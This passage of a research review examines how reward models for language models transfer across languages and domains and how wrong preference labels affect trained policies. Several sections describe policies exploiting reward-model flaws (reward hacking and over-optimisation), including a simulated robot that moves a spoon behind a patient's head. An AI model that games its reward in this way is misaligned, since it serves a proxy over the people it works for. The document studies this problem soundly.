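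Karouzos and colleagues tested how policies trained on preferences handle a change of topic, measuring how often a language model preferred the policy's answer to a human-written one. These win rates are not comparable with pairwise accuracy, but they illustrate a common mistake in measuring transfer, which is to ignore how the model performed before training. After training on summaries of Reddit posts, a Llama 3.1 8B policy won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit and 58.1% on news articles. Karouzos and colleagues interpreted this 32-point gap as over-specialisation. But the untrained model already had a 29-point gap, winning 45.0% on Reddit and 16.0% on news. Training raised the win rate by 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news, so most of the benefit carried over. Less of the benefit carried over with OLMo 3 7B, which in one set-up gained 46 points on Reddit and 28 on news.

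The verdict also depended on the judge's instructions. Policies trained on answers about engineering seemed to do just as well on cooking. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the forum, such as one that treats roasting a turkey as a problem of heat and fat, these policies' win rates fell by 3 to 4 points. Neither set of verdicts is simply wrong, so this is another case of disputed test labels.

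### Sixty-nine changes of task

In the broadest comparison, Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-30B as a reward model on sets of about 650 examples and tested it on 69 shifts between training and test data, such as from one school subject to another, from easy to hard problems, and from ordinary instructions to traps. Average accuracy was 66%, while models trained on the target data came close to 100% in most cases. The labels are mostly clean, so disputed test labels explain little of this gap. The average applies only to this benchmark, because the researchers built some of the tests to make reward models fail.

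Large changes of subject reduced accuracy surprisingly little. A model trained only to judge Python code got 84% of questions on US history right (an appendix gives 90%). But a model trained on maths got only 46% right when the prompt offered a reward for disobeying the instruction, and one trained on US history got 12% right when the correct choice was an unhelpful answer. These models had learned to prefer the kind of answer a helpful person would write, which usually follows the instruction but did not in these tests.

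Clymer and colleagues compared each reward model with a simple rule that picks whichever answer the base model assigns a higher probability. The reward models agreed with this rule on 70% of the target examples, more than the 66% they got right. If reward models generally favour answers that the base model rates as probable, they would also score a misspelt answer lower than a tidy one, even if its content were better, because misspelt text is less probable.

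Clymer and colleagues included Spanish answers, but not Spanish prompts, among the 15 changes they selected as hardest for their benchmark. This fits LeVine and colleagues' finding that changes to the answers do more harm than changes to the prompts. For these 15 changes, Clymer and colleagues publish gains over the base model's rule instead of accuracies, but comparing a gain with that of random guessing gives an approximate accuracy. This is about 82% to 86% for Spanish answers, one of the best results of the 15, and about 40% for sycophancy, where the wrong answer repeats a user's mistake.

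Accuracy was lowest, close to 0%, when the preferred answer was always the shorter one in the training pairs and always the longer one in the test pairs. The reward model had learned to favor shorter answers, and it still did so when a tenth of its training examples came from the target. For sycophancy, by contrast, replacing just 6 of the 650 training examples with target examples raised accuracy dramatically. A few target labels are cheap to collect, so they are worth trying before a more complicated method such as DIAL.

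### How the losses compare

The table combines these results. Points can be compared only between rows with the same letter, because the base models, amount of training data and label quality differ between set-ups. The last column gives the share of its advantage over guessing that the model lost.

| Set-up | Change | Reference accuracy | Accuracy after the change | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
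| A: Wu and Choudhury | Formal to original Reddit English | 72.7% | 67.0% | 5.7 | 25% |
| A | English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 65.9% | 62.0% | 3.9 | 24% |
| B: Le and colleagues | Another helpfulness dataset | 76.2% | 67.8% | 8.4 | 32% |
| B | Another harmlessness dataset | 84.3% | 82.3% | 2.0 | 6% |
| C: Clymer and colleagues | English to Spanish answers | 90–100% (assumed) | 82–86% | 8–14 | 19–28% |
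| C | Python code to US history | 97% | 84% | 13 | 27% |
| C | Python code to common misconceptions | 93.9% | 58.8% | 35.1 | 80% |
| C | Maths to prompts that reward disobedience | 91.9% | 45.6% | 46.3 | All |
| D: LeVine and colleagues | English to French, Spanish and German | 72.3% | 64.4% | 7.9 | 35% |

The reference is a model trained on the target in A, B and C, and the same model's accuracy in English in D. LeVine and colleagues estimate that randomly changing about 15% of the words has a similar effect to the translation in D.

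In three very different set-ups, reward models lost between about a fifth and a third of their advantage over guessing when tested in a new language. All of these languages have plenty of text, so the range is weak evidence about Yoruba, where text is scarcer. Switching to another English dataset can cause as large a loss, and a trap in plain English can erase the whole advantage. The loss seems to depend less on how foreign the text looks than on whether the features that marked the better answer in training still mark it in the target. For example, the rice answer that recommends fast cooling is still the better one in Korean, but a learned preference for short answers fails when the longer answer is right.

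### Wrong labels and a new domain together

A developer who trains a reward model on cheap English labels and then uses it in Thai faces both wrong training labels and a new language. The experiments that change the language do not deliberately flip labels, and nearly all the label-flipping experiments are in English. Karouzos and colleagues leave both label noise and other languages to future work.

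In principle, label noise and translation errors could make each other worse. With 30% of labels flipped at random, a score gap of 2.2 shrinks to 0.66. If translation adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each gap, it would reverse 1.4% of such pairs after clean training, but 25% after training on the flipped labels. If the flips also shrink the model's response to the oddities of translation in the same proportion, the share stays at 1.4%.

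The closest evidence comes from Le and colleagues, who varied the dataset and the source of the training labels together. They trained a small model on the original labels for half of a dataset, used it to label the other half, and trained the large model on those labels. On held-out pairs, the small model disagreed with the original labels about 22% of the time. The table shows the large models' average accuracy over all six datasets and both model families.

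| Training labels | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.2% | 75.0% |
| From the small model | 79.2% | 73.9% |

The worse labels lowered scores by 1.0 points on familiar data and 1.15 on unfamiliar data, so the losses from labels and from the change of dataset roughly add together, with little sign that either makes the other worse. Changing the dataset lowered scores far more, by 5.2 points. Individual results vary a lot, from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of 6.6 on unfamiliar data. The small model's mistakes are also milder than random flips at the same rate. It gives probabilities instead of definite labels, which preserves the uncertainty in close calls, and some of the original labels it disagrees with are probably wrong.

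Le and colleagues reduced the extra loss on unfamiliar data from 1.15 points to 0.23 with ANCHOR, which adds a penalty when the reward model's hidden states for an answer move away from those of the untrained base model. The result gives some support to Hong and colleagues' view that good transfer depends on preserving what the base model already knows. But the weakest of the three penalties Le and colleagues tried worked best, so some movement is useful, as it is in DIAL, which moves the representations on purpose.

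In these experiments, the small model labelled the kind of data it had trained on. A language model that learned mostly from English is in a worse position when it labels Yoruba pairs. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied that situation with images in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They trained a small model on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of distortion, such as blur. For 11 of the 19, a stronger model trained on these labels was less accurate than the small model. Without the distortions, the stronger model was more accurate. Classifying images is far from judging answers, but the experiment would carry over to reward models. A model with weak Yoruba would label Yoruba pairs, and one reward model would be trained on its labels. A second would be trained on correct labels, with as many flipped at random as the weak model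 got wrong, and the two would then be compared.

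## What happens when the reward model trains another model

Developers care more about how a reward model affects the chatbot it trains than about the scores themselves. The chatbot may improve even if the reward model has mediocre accuracy, and it may learn to exploit a flaw in an accurate one.

### How scores change a policy

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses their size. Training looks for the policy with the highest

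average reward − β × distance from the starting policy

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and β sets the price of moving away. The best policy by this measure multiplies the starting policy's odds of writing answer A rather than answer B by e^(score gap / β). For the rice pair, with a gap of 1.5 and β = 1, the factor is 4.5. Wu and colleagues set β to 0.1, which raises it to about 3 million. Training stops long before the policy gets that far, but the formula shows how small flaws grow. If a reward model adds 0.3 to every answer with a bulleted list, the best policy at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a list by 20.

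A developer can also use the reward model to label pairs of answers for DPO. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the developer uses the reward model's scores to pick a better and a worse one, then trains the policy on these pairs. Because the answers are fixed before training starts, the policy can't find new ones during training that the reward model scores too highly.

The usual measure of success is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the new policy's answer to a reference answer. If the reference comes from the policy before training, 50% means no improvement. If it comes from a much stronger model, a win rate of 30% may be a large improvement. Judges' mistakes pull the win rate towards 50%, just as wrong test labels pull measured accuracy towards 50%. If the judge is wrong in a random quarter of comparisons, a policy that gives the better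 answer in 80% of them wins only 65%.

### Reward models from another language

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model in each language of a task and used it to steer policies in all the languages of that task. The tasks were summarization in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. Each starting policy had already been trained on example answers in its own language. For best-of-n, they sampled 64 answers. Reinforcement learning barely improved the dialogue policies, so the only useful dialogue results come from best-of-n.

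Human judges gave the highest win rate, 71.4%, to English dialogue steered by a Spanish reward model. With an English reward model, the win rate was 67.6%. Each figure comes from about 100 comparisons and could be off by 9 points, so the difference doesn't show that the Spanish reward model was better. Spanish dialogue steered by an English reward model won only 52.0% of comparisons.

The summary results are more extensive. The table shows averages of the win rates in the paper's full results. People judged only the English and Spanish summaries, while two language models, PaLM 2-L and GPT-4, judged summaries in all six languages.

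| Method | Judge | Same-language reward model | Reward model from another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | People | 65.0% | 61.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | People | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-n | PaLM 2-L | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| Best-of-n | GPT-4 | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | GPT-4 | 59.0% | 58.4% |

On average, a reward model trained on another language did about as well as one trained on the policy's own language, but it didn't always help. In best-of-n, PaLM 2-L preferred the starting policy in 4 of the 30 transfers, all from Russian or Vietnamese into German or English.

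Wu and colleagues put more emphasis on the cases where the foreign reward model did better. When people judged the models trained with reinforcement learning, those trained with a foreign reward model did better in 8 of 10 comparisons. However, all ten comparisons relied on only two same-language results as baselines, so if those two were slightly low by chance, most of the foreign reward models would look good. The largest lead, 4.8 points for a Vietnamese reward model used to train an English summarization model, could also be due to chance.

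The evidence for the English reward model is stronger. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, it beat the same-language reward model in best-of-n in all five other languages, by 3.7 to 7.1 points, and each win rate is based on thousands of comparisons. But it also had more training data, with 14,031 rated summaries against 7,700 to 8,700 in each other language. Without English as a source or target, the average win rate was 59.6% for foreign reward models and 59.3% for same-language ones. The dialogue data were even more uneven, with 22,076 English pairs and 2,627 Russian ones. In Russian dialogue, the win rate was 59.6% with the English reward model and 52.5% with the Russian one.

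Zero-shot transfer did slightly better than translate-train, with an average win rate of 58.8% against 57.5% over the 30 combinations of source and target language. Most of this difference comes from English as the source, where transfer averaged 64.7% and translate-train 58.7%. For the other five sources, the averages were 57.6% and 57.3%. The English result matters most to developers because most of them have English labels. Its 6-point gap widened to 10 points when the target was Vietnamese.

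These gains also depend on a starting policy that writes the target language well. When Wu and colleagues trained the starting policy on examples machine-translated from English, the best-of-n win rate in Turkish, measured against the ordinary Turkish policy, fell from 67.2% to 47.1%. Reinforcement learning gave better results in four of the five languages, with win rates of 52% to 60%, but in German the policy broke down and won only 29%.

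### Is a foreign reward model harder to exploit?

Wu and colleagues suggest why the foreign reward model sometimes did better. Suppose the people who rated English summaries preferred ones containing "however". The English reward model learns to reward the word, and an English policy can then raise its score by using it. A Turkish policy almost never writes English words, so it can't exploit this flaw and would learn from the sound part of the reward model.

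The first of their three pieces of evidence is that policies steered by a foreign reward model rarely beat those steered by the target-language reward model when that same target-language model is the judge, but often do when PaLM 2-L or GPT-4 is. This would follow if the target-language reward model favored answers that exploit its own flaws. But in best-of-n, the judge appears to be the same reward model that picked the answers, so no other choice among the 64 could score higher with it, even if it had no flaws.

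The second is that translate-train performs worse. A reward model trained on translated labels should have learned the same preferences as the original, but in the policy's language, where the policy can exploit its flaws. The researchers acknowledge that bad translation would produce the same result.

For the third, they predicted the reward models' scores from the words in each summary, ignoring word order. The words explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model scored summaries in its own language, and 63% when it scored summaries in another. This small difference could also arise because reward models score text in another language less consistently.

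Their other results are hard to reconcile with the explanation. They found no clear relationship between how far a policy had moved from its starting point and its win rate, and concluded that they had not observed over-optimisation, where a higher score no longer means a better answer. Yet the explanation requires same-language policies to have over-optimised. It also predicts an advantage for foreign reward models in general, but there was none outside English, though the models' weaker ability in the target language may have cancelled it out. Raising n would be a better test. If the explanation is right, the win rate under a same-language reward model should level off or fall at a smaller n than under a foreign one.

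### Why accuracy barely predicted the benefit

The most awkward result concerns accuracy, which most of the evidence on transfer relies on. The table shows how the six reward models performed on German summaries, with GPT-4 judging the policies.

| Reward model's language | Accuracy on German summaries | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.0% | 49.0% | 59.8% |
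| Spanish | 67.4% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| Turkish | 66.8% | 56.7% | 59.9% |
| Russian | 66.5% | 48.7% | 56.9% |
| Vietnamese | 63.0% | 45.2% | 60.5% |
| English | 62.2% | 52.6% | 59.4% |

The German reward model was the most accurate, but using it for best-of-n brought no improvement. The English one was the least accurate but the second most useful for best-of-n, and the most useful when PaLM 2-L was the judge. The Vietnamese one was the worst for best-of-n but the best for reinforcement learning.

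To measure the relationship in all six languages, Wu and colleagues ranked the source languages for each target, once by accuracy and once by win rate, and compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The average was 0.1, which means the rankings agreed on the order of two source languages about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

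Similarity between languages predicted the benefit no better. For each of 123 grammar and sound features from a linguistic atlas, the researchers tested whether transfer worked better between languages that share the feature. Only four features were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the six expected by chance. The amount of text in each language that the base model was trained on did not match the ranking either. With only six languages, though, this kind of search could miss a moderately strong effect. The rankings of source languages were fairly stable across targets, especially for best-of-n, so a source that works well for several languages is a reasonable choice for a new one.

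Part of the mismatch with accuracy probably comes from how the researchers measured it. The raters had marked single summaries as good or bad, so accuracy is the share of summaries that a reward model puts on the right side of a cut-off, not the share of pairs it ranks correctly. A uniform shift in the scores of German summaries would lower this accuracy without changing which summary best-of-n picks. Wrong test labels may also hide some of the differences between reward models, since accuracy was close to the rate at which human raters agree with one another.

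Other causes would affect pairwise accuracy too. Accuracy counts every test answer equally, while best-of-n depends on the few answers with the highest scores. The test answers may also come from models that write quite differently from the policy. In dialogue, where the researchers did measure pairwise accuracy, the Spanish reward model ranked 65.4% of English pairs correctly, slightly less than the 66.1% for a rule that looked only at length. Using this reward model still led to the 71.4% win rate.

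Under reinforcement learning, the outcome also depends on how well the training works. The Russian summary policies barely changed during training, whichever reward model was used, and their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were 50% to 52.5%. With best-of-n, the same six reward models reached 63% to 70% in Russian, a difference that nobody could have predicted from their accuracy.

Accuracy tables still have some value. Scores on MM-Eval, for example, predicted best-of-n results well in a test on maths problems, where answers are either right or wrong. The summary reward models in this experiment shared a base model, and all scored between 61% and 73%. A gap of 20 points in an accuracy table probably predicts a better policy, but a gap of 3 points between similar reward models is little help in choosing between them. To choose, a developer would do better to have speakers of the target language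 judge a few hundred answers that each reward model picked from the actual policy's samples.

### Labelling a policy's own answers

Hong and colleagues used the reward models from their translation experiment to train policies. In that experiment, the reward models trained on English were more accurate overall. They translated 10,000 prompts into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and sampled four answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A reward model picked the best and worst of the four, and they trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. A language model then compared the policy's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

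Policies trained with the English reward model improved in all four languages, by up to 9.3 points in Spanish. The paper also reports an average increase of 9.5%, which must be relative because no language gained that many points. These policies did better than those trained with the target-language reward model in three languages and equally well in Chinese. The tie is surprising because the English-trained reward models were 11 to 14 points less accurate on Chinese chat. It may have occurred because telling the best of four answers from the worst is easier than choosing between the two answers in a typical test pair.

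In *CROCO*, Zhang and colleagues used a stronger English-trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to train two policies, EuroLLM with nine billion parameters and a version of Aya with three billion. They translated 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and each policy wrote 64 answers per prompt in each language. They used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one. They rejected the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the mean, because earlier work in English had found this better than rejecting the lowest-scoring one.

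On open-ended prompts, the gains depended on the judge. The table gives win rates against the same policy before training, adjusted for answer length.

| Policy | Judge | Lowest of seven languages | Highest of seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B | Qwen3.6-35B | 53.8% (Danish) | 58.4% (Dutch) |
| EuroLLM 9B | Magistral Small | 51.1% (Danish) | 56.9% (English) |
| Aya 3B | Qwen3.6-35B | 55.5% (English) | 66.3% (Dutch) |
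| Aya 3B | Magistral Small | 47.4% (English) | 54.9% (Spanish) |

Magistral is a less accurate judge than Qwen3.6 (78.9% against 90.8% on M-RewardBench), so the win rates from its judgments should be closer to 50%. But if the judges' errors were random, the Dutch win rate should have fallen only from 66.3% with Qwen3.6 to about 61% with Magistral, and it fell to 53.7%. The reward model and the Qwen judge both belong to the Qwen family, so they may share preferences that Magistral lacks. People did not judge any of the answers.

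On EuroEval, a collection of tests with fixed answers, the effects were small. EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings, with changes from −1.3 to +3.6 points. Aya improved in 11 of 14 settings according to the paper's text but in 7 according to its results table, and none of the changes exceeds 0.6 points. The clearer benefit is that this training did little damage. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained Aya to imitate the highest-scoring answers, its scores fell in every language, by more than 10 points in Italian.

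A better Danish policy doesn't prove that the reward model judged Danish well, because a policy can apply what it learned in one language to another. Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM on English pairs alone and tested it in the six other languages. It gained an average of 0.6 points in the five languages other than Italian, compared with 0.3 points after training on pairs in the target language. Target-language pairs did much better only in Italian (+3.6 against −0.7). The open-ended results for Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh are more encouraging, since EuroLLM improved in all four after training on pairs in that language, though these results were also judged by a language model.

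The team also tried having the reward model score the policy's new Danish answers throughout training, so the policy could adapt to the scores. This brought almost no gain, while training on fixed pairs brought about 0.6 points. The researchers suspect that the policy was exploiting the reward model's biases. If so, a Danish policy can exploit an English-trained reward model, contrary to what Wu's explanation would suggest. But the test covered one language, with 16 answers per prompt instead of 64, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

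*GRPO Beyond English* trains policies with a program that checks whether the final answer to a problem is correct, not with a learned reward model. Its "native" and "English" rewards add a bonus to correct answers if the policy reasoned in the language of the prompt or in English, respectively. The study therefore can't show how well a reward model transfers, but it does show how much policies differ between languages when the check on answers is equally reliable in all of them. Training on Spanish problems raised French scores by 24.6 points, almost as much as training on French ones (25.6). Training on Swahili problems raised Swahili scores by 32.2 points, while the best other training language raised them by only 20.5. So when a policy improves less in Swahili than in French, the reward model may not be the cause.

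### Wrong training labels and the trained policy

With enough data, random flips in the training labels mainly make reinforcement learning change the policy less. If 30% of labels are flipped, a score gap of 2.2 between two answers shrinks to 0.66, so at β = 1 the ideal policy multiplies the better answer's odds by 1.9 instead of 9. A developer can undo much of this with a smaller β. The greater danger is that wrong labels leave flaws in the reward model that appear only once the policy writes answers unlike those in the training data.

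In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this danger with simulated robots instead of language models. In one task, a robot arm has to feed a patient with a spoon. A reward model trained on clean labels ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model learned that a lower value for the spoon's position relative to the mouth is better. That value keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head.

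They then simulated an annotator who chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which made just under 3% of the training labels wrong. They measured how far the learned reward was from the true one using a distance that is 0 when two rewards are equivalent.

| Training labels | Distance from the true reward, on the training data | Distance from the true reward, on behaviour during reinforcement learning |
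|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from noisy labels looked closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels when compared on the training data, but it was further away once a policy had optimised it. The first result may arise because this kind of noise shows how close two options are in quality, which clean labels do not. Tien and colleagues link the second to the policy straying much further from the training data with the noisy reward (a divergence of 13.2, against 4.7 with the clean one). When they removed the features that had no bearing on the true reward, the difference in divergence almost disappeared (8.0 against 7.0).

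The distances are averages of three runs on one task, and on another task with a large dataset, the noisy reward caused slightly less straying than the clean one. Test accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because for two of the four kinds of noise tested, it was at least as high as with clean labels even though the trained policies did far worse. The same could plausibly happen with language models, because their text has many features with no direct bearing on quality, such as length and formatting.

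Most experiments with language models train the policy directly on preference pairs with some labels flipped, without a separate reward model. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that added noise does more damage at higher flip rates. Below a flip rate of 30%, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The theory of random flips would predict this pattern if policies improve slowly with more data, because the number of clean labels that would be as useful as the noisy dataset falls toward zero as the flip rate nears 50%. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45%, and did harm only when the labels were completely random.

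The study also reports that three kinds of noise were about equally harmful when applied at the same rate. This can't be true of every kind of noise, because in experiments by Cho and colleagues, flipping labels based on answer length did far more damage than flipping them at random.

A moderate flip rate can harm a policy much more than accuracy figures suggest. Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in UltraFeedback at random, then used the data to train Mistral-7B with SimPO, a common variant of DPO, and with GAPO, their own method. They compared the model's answers with GPT-4's. Before preference training, its win rate was 17.1%.

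| Method | Original labels | 20% flipped | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 32.1% | 25.1% | 47% |
| GAPO | 35.7% | 27.8% | 42% |

Over repeated runs with the original labels, SimPO's win rate varied by only about 1.4 points, so the loss is too large to be chance. Dr.DPO, which reached 27.4% with flipped labels, can't be distinguished from GAPO. In the same researchers' accuracy test, which used a smaller model and different data, flipping 20% of the labels had lowered DPO's accuracy by less than half a point. Accuracy also drops at higher flip rates. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), flipping 40% of the labels reduced a DPO policy's accuracy on held-out pairs from 63.6% to 55.2%, erasing more than 60% of its advantage over guessing.

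Methods for handling wrong labels can prevent much of this loss. The win rate of the method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it stayed above that of ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. So part of the benefit must come from something other than undoing the flips, such as correcting errors already in the "clean" data.

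When there is a separate reward model, the correction for label noise has to come before reinforcement learning starts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that the policy writes new answers during reinforcement learning, so there are no labelled pairs left to correct. They correct the reward model's loss instead, with a formula that equals forward correction apart from a constant. They also prove that overestimating the flip rate is safe, but the proof assumes that judges would always agree on the better answer if there were no noise.
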